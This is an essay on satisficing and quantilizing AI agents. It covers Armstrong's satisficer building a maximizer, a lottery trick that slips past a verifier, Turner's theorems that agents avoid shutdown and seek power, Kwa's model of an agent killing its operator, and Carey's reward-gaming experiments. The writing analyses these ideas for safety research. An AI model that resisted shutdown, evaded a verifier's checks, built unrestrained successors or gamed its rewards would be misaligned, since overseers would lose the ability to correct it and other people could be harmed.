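Arbital's meliorizer, which switches only to policies with higher expected utility, is in one respect even less stable than a satisficer. If a maximizing version of itself would have higher expected utility than its current policy, the meliorizer's rule favors the switch, while the satisficer's rule only allows it.

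Yudkowsky cautions that a stable agent, such as a paperclip maximizer, is not necessarily a good one. Designers still need a satisficer to be stable, because their conclusions about how it behaves apply only while it remains a satisficer.

### A reason to stay a satisficer

A philosophical defense could help if it gave the agent a reason not to become or build a maximizer. Tucker's Asymmetry principle does the opposite in Sally's case, because it permits passing up a better option only for one that is good enough. If nine expected paperclips is good enough and 8.5 is not, Sally would be mistaken to stay as she is. Above the threshold, Asymmetry allows her either to stay as she is or to become a maximizer. Slote also concedes that becoming one is permissible when he accepts that optimizers are rational.

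Tucker gives the example of a satisficer called Suzy, who sometimes takes an option that is good enough because it gets her what she really wants. If a doctor offered her a pill that would turn her into a maximizer, she could expect to have enough after taking it, so the pill wouldn't threaten anything she wants. But a motivated submaximizer may have a strong reason to refuse the same pill. If she cares about respecting other people's rights, and the pill would make her ready to violate them, she has as much reason to refuse it as to refuse any other way of violating them.

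A radical satisficer has no reason to refuse to become or build a maximizer. Philosophers have struggled to defend the rationality of radical satisficing, but even if they succeeded, Armstrong's argument would still hold.

A defender of Suzy could say that if she became a maximizer, she might gamble away what she has, which is already enough. If her aim is actually to have enough, this is true and gives her a good reason to refuse. But the bounded-utility maximizer refuses uncapped successors for the same reason. Suzy's reason comes from what she wants to happen, so she would have it whether or not it is rational to choose something worse.

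Instrumental defenses give an agent even less reason to keep its satisficing rule. Schmidtz's house hunter keeps her threshold only while it is useful to her. If someone offered her an assistant who could search every option without using any of her time, effort or money, she would have every reason to accept and let the assistant maximize.

To resist becoming or building a maximizer, an agent would need to think that maximizing was wrong, or to have a separate aim concerning its own decision rule or its successors. Slote comes closest to the first when he calls moderation a minor virtue and finds optimizers grasping. Someone who valued her own moderation could refuse the pill because she feared becoming someone she would dislike. But Slote doesn't claim that everyone must value moderation in this way, and valuing it in oneself may not be enough. A moderate house seller who would never haggle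 might still leave the sale to a broker who haggles over every dollar, unless she also objected to having it done on her behalf.

Tenenbaum comes closer to the second, since an agent with vague aims might want to keep them vague. But Armstrong's agent already has a precise aim, and none of these defenses gives it a reason to keep its rule.

Moderation about one goal may also not be enough. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they might consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie could reliably grant wishes and would truthfully list the side effects. Slote's wisher could be content with a modest fortune for his family and still say yes. On that page's account, an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. An agent that is moderate about paperclips but has one other open-ended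 goal therefore has a reason to build a maximizer for that goal.

Designers could add the missing aim themselves. One of Armstrong's critics doubted that such additions would last. He compared Armstrong's satisficer to an honest man modeled as someone who wants only to maximize his money, but lives under a law he can suspend whenever he likes. He argued that the agent will see anything outside its utility function as an unnecessary imposition and ignore it if it can. This objection applies to an agent that aims at paperclips and has a threshold attached as a restraint, but not to one whose only aim is to have nine, because the threshold is part of that aim and the agent would gain nothing by escaping it. Designers could likewise make a ban on maximizing successors one of the things the agent cares about.

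Specifying what the ban forbids is harder. Armstrong agreed that a rule against unleashing or becoming "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to code. The self-replicating factory isn't a maximizer, and neither is a successor that accepts only plans with at least 10³⁰ expected paperclips. That successor is formally a satisficer, but it would be about as bad for people as a maximizer.

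### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Armstrong tried in 2015 to describe the missing restraint directly. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, he set aside the usual definition with its fixed threshold and started from what people intuitively want, an agent that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the universe. His list of requirements for such an agent, which he calls S(u), includes these:

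- It would not effectively help a maximizer of its own goal, u.
- It would not effectively resist an agent that tried to minimize u.
- It would not have large effects for small gains in u.
- Its existence would make little difference to agents with all sorts of other goals.

The first requirement, that the agent not help a maximizer, should also keep it from building one. The second is there because an agent with a threshold can become dangerous when something threatens its ability to reach it. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile agent made the threshold hard to reach, an ordinary satisficer would use everything it had to fight back. Armstrong wanted an agent that would give up the goal when reaching it became too disruptive. He noted that people who design satisficers usually consider how hard a goal is before they choose a threshold, and he wanted to automate that judgment too.

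Another commenter proposed keeping the threshold but having the satisficer consider its options in order, starting with those that require the least effort and do the least harm to others. Asked to keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there. But building a maximizer could come early in the search if options are ranked by effort. It would come late only if the measure of harm included everything the maximizer would go on to do, which designers can't predict.

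In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), Armstrong proposed a construction with two agents, a designer and a verifier. The designer wants to increase u and decrease another quantity, v, but doesn't yet know what either is. It can only design a satisficer, which people will then give the goal u. Before they build it, the verifier examines the design and can veto it. The verifier mainly wants to increase v, but also cares very slightly about u. The designer won't propose a satisficer that would raise v, and the verifier will reject one that would lower v. Because the designer doesn't know what v is, it has to propose a satisficer that leaves almost everything alone except u. Armstrong thought the resulting satisficers would be "poor allies and weak enemies", and that the design seemed to work for the moment.

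The restraint here comes from two maximizers with opposed goals, a designer and a verifier. They are supposed to select a satisficer that won't do anything drastic, including through its successors, so the satisficer doesn't need to value its own moderation.

A commenter called jessicata doubted that it would be selected so well. She first suggested that the satisficer might destroy what people value without affecting any v that the designer considered. Armstrong replied that it would have to destroy or neutralize people to do so, which would make things much easier for any later agent trying to increase v, so the effect would still show up. Her next objection, which is harder to answer, was that the satisficer could hold a lottery between a maximizer of v and a minimizer of v, and let the winner take over the world. Suppose v would otherwise be 0.5, the maximizer would raise it to 1 and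 the minimizer would lower it to 0. With equal chances, the expected value of v is still 0.5. By adjusting the chances and including many different goals in the lottery, the satisficer could keep the expected value of nearly every v unchanged. The verifier, which checks only expected values, would find almost nothing to veto, and a maximizer with a goal unlike anything people want would probably take over the world.

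## An agent that picks at random above its threshold: seeking power without maximizing

Armstrong's satisficer is dangerous because it may become or build a maximizer. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argues that a satisficer can be dangerous without doing either. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to choose outcomes they can reach only by gaining power. Power here roughly means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A switched-off agent can't bring about anything, so avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power.

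Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that most goals give an optimal agent a reason to avoid being shut down and to keep its options open. The 2022 proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

### Three fruits and six goals

An expected-utility satisficer's rule does not specify which acceptable option it takes. Turner's satisficer picks one at random, with equal probability for each.

Suppose a robot in an orchard can reach a cherry from where it stands, but to get an apple or a banana it must first seize the only ladder, which everybody shares. The three fruits have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the robot's threshold is 3, so two of the fruits are always good enough. The numbers come from an appendix to the full version of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which applies them to the video game Pac-Man, where the player either dies at once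 or stays alive and reaches one of two fruits.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Chance that a maximizer takes the ladder | Chance that the satisficer takes the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| | | Average | 2/3 | 2/3 |

On average, the satisficer takes the ladder exactly as often as the maximizer does. But the pattern is different. The maximizer certainly takes the ladder under four of the six goals and certainly leaves it under the other two. The satisficer certainly takes it under two goals and is equally likely to take it or leave it under the other four. (A caption in the appendix wrongly claims that the satisficer favors the larger side under two thirds of the goals. Two thirds is its average probability of choosing that side.)

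Changing the threshold doesn't change how often the satisficer takes the ladder on average. With a threshold of 7, only the best fruit is acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like the maximizer. With a threshold of 0, it takes the ladder two thirds of the time whatever its goal. Across the six goals, each fruit has each utility equally often, so an agent that looks only at utilities chooses each fruit a third of the time on average. Since two of the three fruits require the ladder, it takes the ladder two thirds of the time on average.

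### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli trace the tendency to retargetability. An agent's decision-making is retargetable if changing its goal readily changes its choice. Whenever the maximizer in the orchard chooses the cherry, swapping the cherry's utility with the apple's makes it choose the apple, and swapping it with the banana's makes it choose the banana. So for each goal that leads it to the cherry, two others lead it to the ladder. A robot built to take the cherry regardless of its utilities would not be retargetable.

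The general theorem concerns a smaller set of options, A, and a larger set, B. In the orchard, A contains the cherry and B contains the apple and the banana. Take any goal, and consider every way of reassigning its utilities among the outcomes. Then

(number of reassigned goals that make B more likely than A) ≥ n × (number that make A more likely than B)

where n is the number of copies of A that B contains. In the orchard n is 2. The maximizer satisfies the inequality because 4 ≥ 2 × 2, and the satisficer satisfies it because 2 ≥ 2 × 0. Goals that make the two sides equally likely don't count for either.

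The theorem for satisficers requires that the agent have a finite number of options and that B contain copies of A. Swapping outcomes in pairs must turn A into each copy without disturbing the other copies or changing the full list of options. A related theorem covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. Such agents include one that always picks the worst option and a quantilizer that samples with equal probability from the top fraction of all its options.

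The theorem requires more than B containing more options, so it may not apply if power brings the agent only gambles. Suppose the ladder leads only to two sealed boxes. One contains an apple with probability 0.7 and otherwise a banana, and the other has the opposite odds. There are still two options with the ladder and one without, but neither box is a copy of a guaranteed cherry. If the utilities are 10, 8 and 0 and the threshold is 7.5, the satisficer leaves the ladder alone under four of the six goals. When the cherry is worth 8, for example, the better box is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7.

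### When the harmless outcome is already the best

The tendency to seek power can be much stronger when power makes more outcomes reachable. Suppose 50 of 100 possible outcomes meet the agent's threshold, and the agent can reach only one of those 50 without seizing power. The satisficer then chooses that one only 2 percent of the time.

Now suppose the designers have specified the goal so well that the harmless outcome is the best of all 100. A maximizer would choose it every time. The satisficer would still seize power 98 percent of the time, because it picks at random from the 50 acceptable outcomes and 49 of them require seizing power.

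In the pink car case, the highest-scoring plan was the worst, so designers had a reason to want an agent that stopped short of it. But an agent that picks at random above its threshold can seize power even while aiming for something quite ordinary. Turner thinks alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people intend, is hard for agents that choose by expected utility because they are so easy to redirect, not because they maximize too hard. On this view, making an agent try less hard leaves the main difficulty in place.

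### A random turn and a random destination

Turner's satisficer chooses an outcome at random and then does whatever it takes to bring that outcome about, so a random choice can lead it to seek power. A robot that just moved its arms at random would be very unlikely to get hold of the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

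They illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that any first move except down is fatal. A player that chooses its first move at random has a one in five chance of surviving. Another player chooses at random among the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then plays to reach that screen. Far more of those screens show places outside the first room than inside it, so this player will almost certainly climb down and leave.

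The second player has to be able to carry out its plan. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to train a player that could leave the first room, so no change in the reward could redirect its players to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm, to be more retargetable because it explores much better. They speculate that learning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful algorithm can train an agent for many different tasks. If so, designers can't simply do without retargetability, because it is much of what makes the algorithm useful.

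### Which agents escape

Turner thinks the result doesn't apply to imitation. A system trained to imitate people doesn't compare the expected utilities of its options, and nobody can redirect it by moving utilities from one outcome to another. It is biased toward the behavior in its examples, so if people in the orchard share the ladder, it will tend to share it too. But it is less flexible, since it may do badly at tasks that people can't demonstrate.

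The three kinds of satisficer also differ here. The theorem covers the expected-utility satisficer if it picks at random among acceptable options, and the bounded-utility maximizer if it breaks ties at random. If the maximizer's designers cap its utility at 5, the values 10, 5 and 0 become 5, 5 and 0, and the maximizer takes the ladder exactly as often as the satisficer in the table.

The search satisficer can avoid the tendency to seek power if it always considers the cherry first. It then takes the cherry under the four goals that make the cherry worth at least 3. It takes the ladder under only two of the six goals, half as often as the other agents do on average. But it would take the ladder under all six if it considered the apple and the banana first.

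### How much the counting shows

The figure of two thirds is an average over six goals, and it is a probability only if all six are equally likely. Designers don't choose goals at random. Designers who wanted the ladder left alone would be unlikely to choose a goal that made the cherry worthless.

Thorstad (2026) develops this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He observes that an agent acts on the goal it has, and that rearranging its utilities tells us little about what it will do. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearranged goals that favor a crime, but it doesn't make the actual person any more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent with reasonable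 training and some capacity to learn values may be in little danger of acquiring most of the goals that the theorems count.

Thorstad is criticizing the 2021 work on optimal agents, though he expects many of his remarks to apply to its extensions. This remark applies to satisficers only in part, because it concerns which outcomes reach the threshold. If the helper's threshold is 0, only helping is acceptable, and the number of possible crimes makes no difference. But the satisficer chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. When the cherry is worth 10 and the apple 5, it takes the ladder half the time under its actual goal, without any rearrangement. A satisficer is safe from this only if its goal puts every harmful outcome below the threshold, and designers who could guarantee that would have solved most of the problem that led them to satisficing.

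Another of Thorstad's objections also bears on satisficers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's counting argument implies that most goals favor going there. If agents would really go there, designers have an easy fix for power-seeking. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one, then counting states is not a good guide to its behavior.

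For a maximizer, this is a real dilemma. Suppose the robot can reach eight identical cherries without the ladder. A maximizer that values them all equally still takes the ladder under four of the six goals, because duplicates don't make a cherry any better. But the random satisficer does respond to duplicates. When cherries and one other fruit are acceptable, it has nine acceptable options and takes the ladder only one time in nine. Its average probability of taking the ladder falls from 2/3 to

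(4 × 1/9 + 2 × 1)/6 ≈ 0.41

So designers could make this satisficer safer with a trick that wouldn't work on a maximizer. The trick fails when cherries are worth 0, because the robot won't take an unacceptable cherry however many there are. It can also backfire, since listing more fruits that require the ladder would make the robot more likely to take the ladder. The satisficer's behavior therefore depends on how its designers divide the world into options, which has nothing to do with what anyone values.

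### From a ladder to a catastrophe

Even if an agent tends to seek power in Turner's sense, it may not do anything terrible. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many of the theorems show only that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid being shut down.

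This objection applies to satisficers as much as to maximizers. In the orchard, I stipulated that the apple and banana require the ladder, and that taking the ladder harms other people. The theorem doesn't establish that real outcomes divide this way, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that they do. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds only a few aims useful for most goals if we assume little about an agent's designers. These include keeping options open, preserving one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. If so, the outcomes that give an agent more power over people might not be the larger group.

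Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. They speculate that training may give advanced agents internal goals, that different rewards would produce different goals, and that most rewards would then produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond the theorems and needs its own detailed argument. That seems right, and it also limits what we can infer from the orchard about a trained system, which may have neither a clear goal nor a clear threshold.

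Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the idea of power-seeking. He considers agents with randomly generated goals and defines several ways one position can give an agent more power than another. Under the simplest definition, the more powerful position offers every option the other does and at least one more, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. But real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such agents will favor.

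His proof uses two kinds of agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. The first position lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, so it prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please finds one outcome perfect and three worthless. It prefers the second position, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for both kinds of agent.

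Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so his results don't formally cover satisficers. But his example suggests that a threshold can make an agent's behavior harder to predict. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent that is easy to please would accept either position. If it can choose between them at random, we can no longer predict from its goal which one it will take.

Tarsney expects the tendency to matter most when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. The result is similar for a satisficer that chooses at random, but the reason is that nearly all the outcomes it finds acceptable may require such power, as in the case with 100 outcomes. A satisfactory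 alternative that doesn't require this power might keep a maximizer from giving up a lot to get it, but for the satisficer it would be only one more option to choose from at random.

### If satisficing were rational

None of these objections depends on whether satisficing is rational, and neither does the theorem. Suppose philosophers proved that Tucker's radical satisficer makes no mistake. When the cherry is worth 10 and the apple 5, the robot could rationally choose either, since both are good enough. It would still take the ladder half the time, because the proof would not change how many acceptable fruits are on each side. Whenever it took the ladder, it would get the worse fruit. A defense of radical satisficing could excuse that loss of 5 units of utility, but the other people in the orchard would still be without a ladder.

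Slote's moderate person might well leave the ladder where it is. She has a cherry and doesn't need anything more, which gives her a reason to prefer the cherry. The robot has no such reason, because it chooses at random among everything that is good enough, and proving that it may rationally settle for less doesn't give it one.

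## The quantilizer: sampling from the better part of ordinary behavior

The robot in the orchard takes the ladder so often because it is equally likely to pick any acceptable fruit, however unusual the means of getting it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also chooses at random among high-scoring options, but it gives more weight to what people ordinarily do. Taylor, who raised the lottery objection to Armstrong's satisficer under the name jessicata, introduced the design in 2015. MIRI calls it a formalization of satisficing, although the best argument for it is about maximizing.

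### Ten ways to paint a car

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution. It then draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose designers study how people respond when someone asks them to paint a car pink. The table lists ten responses and shows how often two quantilizers would choose each. The numbers are invented.

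| Action | Expected utility | Base | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a maximizer to do the job | 0.99999999 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Apply ten coats, seal the garage and keep everyone out | 0.9999 | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| Strip the old paint and apply three coats | 0.99 | 3.999% | 39.99% | 99.9% |
| Apply two coats and inspect them | 0.98 | 6% | 60% | 0 |
| Hire a professional | 0.97 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
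| Apply one coat | 0.96 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Use a spray can | 0.85 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Use leftover house paint | 0.70 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a neighbor to do it | 0.30 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the car alone | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The first four actions make up exactly 10 percent of the base distribution, so the 0.1-quantilizer keeps those four and takes each ten times as often as people do. The first two actions make up very little of the top 1 percent and the third makes up the rest, so the 0.01-quantilizer nearly always takes the third. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates people. When q is close enough to zero, the quantilizer always takes the highest-ranking action that people ever take, which here is building a maximizer.

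An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.98 would accept the same four actions as the 0.1-quantilizer. If it chose among them with equal probability, it would build a maximizer a quarter of the time, whereas the quantilizer does so once in 100,000 tries. Neither agent maximizes, so the quantilizer's advantage must come from the base distribution.

Not every agent called a quantilizer samples from ordinary behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a "quantilising agent" that visits every state, picks one at random from those where the observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. This makes it a random satisficer. It does well if states with a falsely high observed reward are rare, but giving every qualifying state equal weight also makes an agent easy to retarget toward seeking power.

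### Why the bound holds

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by at most 1/q and drops the others, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

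The designers don't have to know whether the harm will be damage to the garage, a quarrel with the neighbors or something nobody has thought of. If people seldom cause it when they act normally, a 0.1-quantilizer will cause at most ten times as much on average as they do, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much.

This applies to building a maximizer if we assign that action a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the probability of building one. With a base probability of one in a million and q = 0.01, that probability is at most one in ten thousand, and the table shows that it can reach this limit.

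### Many choices

A one-in-ten-thousand chance of building a maximizer may be acceptable for one decision. But an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with this chance, has about a 63 percent chance of building at least one. For people acting according to the base distribution, the chance would be about 1 percent.

The bound weakens much faster when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose three steps cause disaster only when combined, and people take all three only once in a million tries. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can make each step up to 100 times as likely, and so the combination up to 100³, or a million, times as likely. The bound then no longer rules out a 100% chance of disaster.

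The agent could quantilize whole plans instead. Any combination of steps would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, but the agent would have to spread the same amount of selection over every step. With ten independent steps and an even spread, it could restrict each step only to the best 63 percent of ordinary behavior, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. With a hundred steps, it could restrict each only to the best 95 percent. A long plan that keeps the original bound is therefore barely better at each step than what people would ordinarily do.

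Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, proposes an intermediate approach for Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Her variant replaces the arbitrary unknown cost with an unknown penalty applied at each step. This allows more optimization, but it covers the three-step disaster only if each state in the model records the earlier steps.

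### Maximizing what the designers can be sure of

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any agent that keeps every possible expected harm within the same bound. Suppose designers require that no expected harm be more than ten times what it would be under the base distribution. For any action, there is a possible harm that only that action causes, so the agent may not take any action more than ten times as often as people do. To maximize expected utility within this limit, the agent takes the top-ranked action ten times as often as people do, then does the same with the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a 0.1-quantilizer.

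*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) interprets the result by treating the utility function as an estimate of what people really want that is accurate on average for ordinary actions. For other actions, the agent assumes the worst, as if an adversary had placed the errors where they would do the most harm. The more probability the agent puts on one rare action, the more it loses if the adversary has placed an error there.

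Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts the guarantee in a form that designers can use to compare values of q. If the proxy leaves out losses that average at most k under the base distribution, and never leaves out gains, then

true expected value ≥ expected proxy utility − k/q

In the car example, the expected proxy utility is 0.789 when q is 1, 0.984 when q is 0.1 and 0.990 when q is 0.01. If k is 0.001, the guaranteed values are 0.788, 0.974 and 0.890, so q = 0.1 is the best of the three. If the designers trust the proxy less and set k at 0.1, the guarantee for q = 0.1 drops below zero. They would do better with q = 0.5, which guarantees 0.768. In Taylor's version, an agent that can't guarantee a positive value does nothing.

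So a quantilizer is still a maximizer, but it maximizes a guarantee rather than the proxy. It has no fixed level that counts as good enough. If every ordinary way of painting the car were hopeless, it would still choose from the best tenth of them. Its designers pass up a higher proxy score because they distrust the proxy, so they don't need Slote's moderate person or Tucker's Asymmetry principle to justify the design.

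### Would it build a maximizer?

Armstrong's satisficer has no reason to refuse a maximizing successor, because the successor will meet its threshold. MIRI argues that this doesn't apply to Taylor's quantilizer, because maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". Writing on LessWrong likewise suggests that the design may be progress toward a mild optimizer that stays mild, since a quantilizer isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer.

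However, the quantilizer in the table ranks building a maximizer above every other action. It rarely builds one only because people rarely do. If 5 percent of people built a maximizer to do the job, that action alone would fill the top 1 percent, and the 0.01-quantilizer would choose it every time. A base distribution drawn from office workers who delegate nothing to software could prevent this, but one drawn from engineers who routinely run powerful optimizers might not.

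The base distribution also has to keep working for as long as the agent runs. If the agent revises its own code 300 times, with at most a one in ten thousand chance of becoming a maximizer each time, the total chance is at most about 3 percent, far lower than the 95 percent for the satisficer that had a 1 percent chance at each revision.

Whether the agent has any reason of its own to remain a quantilizer depends on its goal. If it cares only about the proxy, and its designers have added the random draw as a restraint, it does worse by its own measure each time it passes up the top action. If it cares about the guarantee, it has a reason not to hand control to a maximizer of the proxy, because an adversary could spoil whatever the maximizer does. The bounded-utility maximizer has the same kind of reason to refuse an uncapped successor. But an agent that cares about the guarantee could still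 approve of another successor that offered an equally good one, so even this agent is not committed to quantilizing as such.

### Is the random draw wasteful?

The 0.1-quantilizer usually applies two coats, which scores 0.98, although it has calculated that stripping the car first would score 0.99. The agent that sometimes tossed a coin and left the car alone also gave up a higher score, but it gained nothing by doing so. The quantilizer limits the risk from stripping, which might cause harm that the proxy leaves out, such as toxic dust. If it always stripped the car, it would do so 25 times as often as people do.

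Randomness is important for this protection because spreading the choice over many actions limits the harm to some multiple of the harm from ordinary behavior. Carey points out that other ways of combining imitation with optimization score each action on both its proxy reward and its resemblance to what people do, then take the single best one. When possible actions form a continuous range, each has a base probability of zero, so no multiple of the harm from ordinary behavior limits the harm from choosing the same action every time.

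The loss can still be needless if the designers know more than the guarantee assumes. If they are sure that stripping the car is safe, they gain nothing when the agent applies two coats instead. A designer who could put sensible probabilities on the proxy's errors would usually expect to do better by choosing the action with the highest expected true value than by planning for an adversary, which is reasonable when she has no idea where the errors are.

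### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody knows how to write down a base distribution for every task. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests getting one from a language model trained on human text. The designers would tell the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and ask it to describe what it would do. The quantilizer would then sample many answers and return the best.

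The model could easily imitate someone who only thinks of himself as good. Jermyn worries more that as q gets smaller, the quantilizer will select descriptions of people more capable than anyone alive, and eventually perhaps of a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant and kindly biologist. The bound still holds, but it is a multiple of the harm from the model's own output, which may be much greater than the harm people would do.

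The model could also be too accurate. If it could predict exactly what a person would do, its base distribution would contain only one action, and the quantilizer would have nothing better to choose.

### Good results that are rare

The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people would find a cure for a certain disease once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will find it at most once in ten million. According to an argument on LessWrong, the same problem arises in the long run, because a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a good future that is very improbable as things stand.

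Choosing a smaller q is dangerous and also takes more computation. According to Jermyn, the computation required grows in proportion to 1/q, while the optimization gained grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Sampling 100 answers narrows the choice by about 6.6 bits, and sampling a million narrows it by about 20. He doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. A commenter replied that quantilizing is meant to be safer than a system without a generative model, rather than to improve on the generative model, in cases where the training data are safe and a little selection is enough.

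### Dangerous actions that are common

A quantilizer is also unsafe if most of the ordinary plans that do well are dangerous. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) uses a toy model to show how this can happen even when each dangerous act is extremely rare. An agent has to place a row of toy bricks while a human operator watches. At each step, it may place a normal brick, place a wobbly one, do nothing, or press a button that kills the operator and places a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the chance of pressing the button to 10⁻²⁰ per step. Kwa then considers only the sequences that complete the row, much as a quantilizer samples only from plans that score well.

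If both kinds of brick are acceptable, the operator is safe for about 10²⁰ steps. Suppose instead that the operator is clumsy and will knock over any structure with a wobbly brick in it. While he is alive, the agent has to place a normal brick every time. After his death, either kind will do, so each step that remains when he dies roughly doubles the number of successful sequences. With 75 steps, more than 99 percent of the probability of success lies in sequences where he dies.

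This doesn't contradict Taylor's bound. Random behavior in the game completes a row of 75 bricks only about once in 10⁴² attempts, so an agent that always succeeds corresponds to a q of about 10⁻⁴². The bound then allows about 10⁴² times the original risk, which is too loose to be useful. The same is true of any task that ordinary behavior almost never accomplishes, because succeeding reliably requires a very small q.

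MIRI acknowledges a related weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose each ordinary action is equally likely to cause 1,000 units of hidden good in the distant future or 1,000 units of hidden harm. When people act, the good and harm cancel out on average. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could draw only harmful actions if those happened to score slightly better on the proxy. The bound counts only the harm, so it would allow an expected loss of up to 5,000 units.

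### Carey's conditions

Carey asked which method gives designers the best guarantee when they don't know what the proxy leaves out. The answer depends on whether the proxy's errors can be unlimited in one direction or both.

| What the proxy may leave out | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited losses, but only limited gains | Quantilizing |
| Only limited losses, but unlimited gains | Maximizing the proxy or imitating people |
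| Unlimited losses and unlimited gains | Imitating people |

A quantilizer can fail in the last case because it might stop taking an ordinary action with enormous unseen benefits. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) suggests that this case best describes a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have effects far into the future. For more limited tasks, he thinks quantilizing could make sense if a small improvement on human performance is enough, people have put everything important into either the goal or their demonstrations, and the AI won't make great unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also reward some fairly common actions much more than the average action, because otherwise imitation is safer and almost as good.

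Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the first, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward and stay upright, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. A reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy fell over. In the second, a pinball game, another maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely, instead of playing normally as the designers wanted. The third task was to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.

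Quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also hopped much better than the plain imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where Carey's theory gave a guarantee, so the results didn't follow the theory closely. A likely reason is that the programs had to learn the base distribution from a limited number of examples, 380 games for pinball, and could only approximate the better part of it.

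### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models already use a method similar to quantilization, although the wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer itself more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. The method, best-of-N sampling, returns the highest-scoring of N answers. It can return an answer only if the model generates that answer at least once in N tries, so the probability of returning it is at most N times the probability of generating it in a single try. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer, and an answer with a one in a million chance of being generated in a single try has at most a one in ten thousand chance of being returned.

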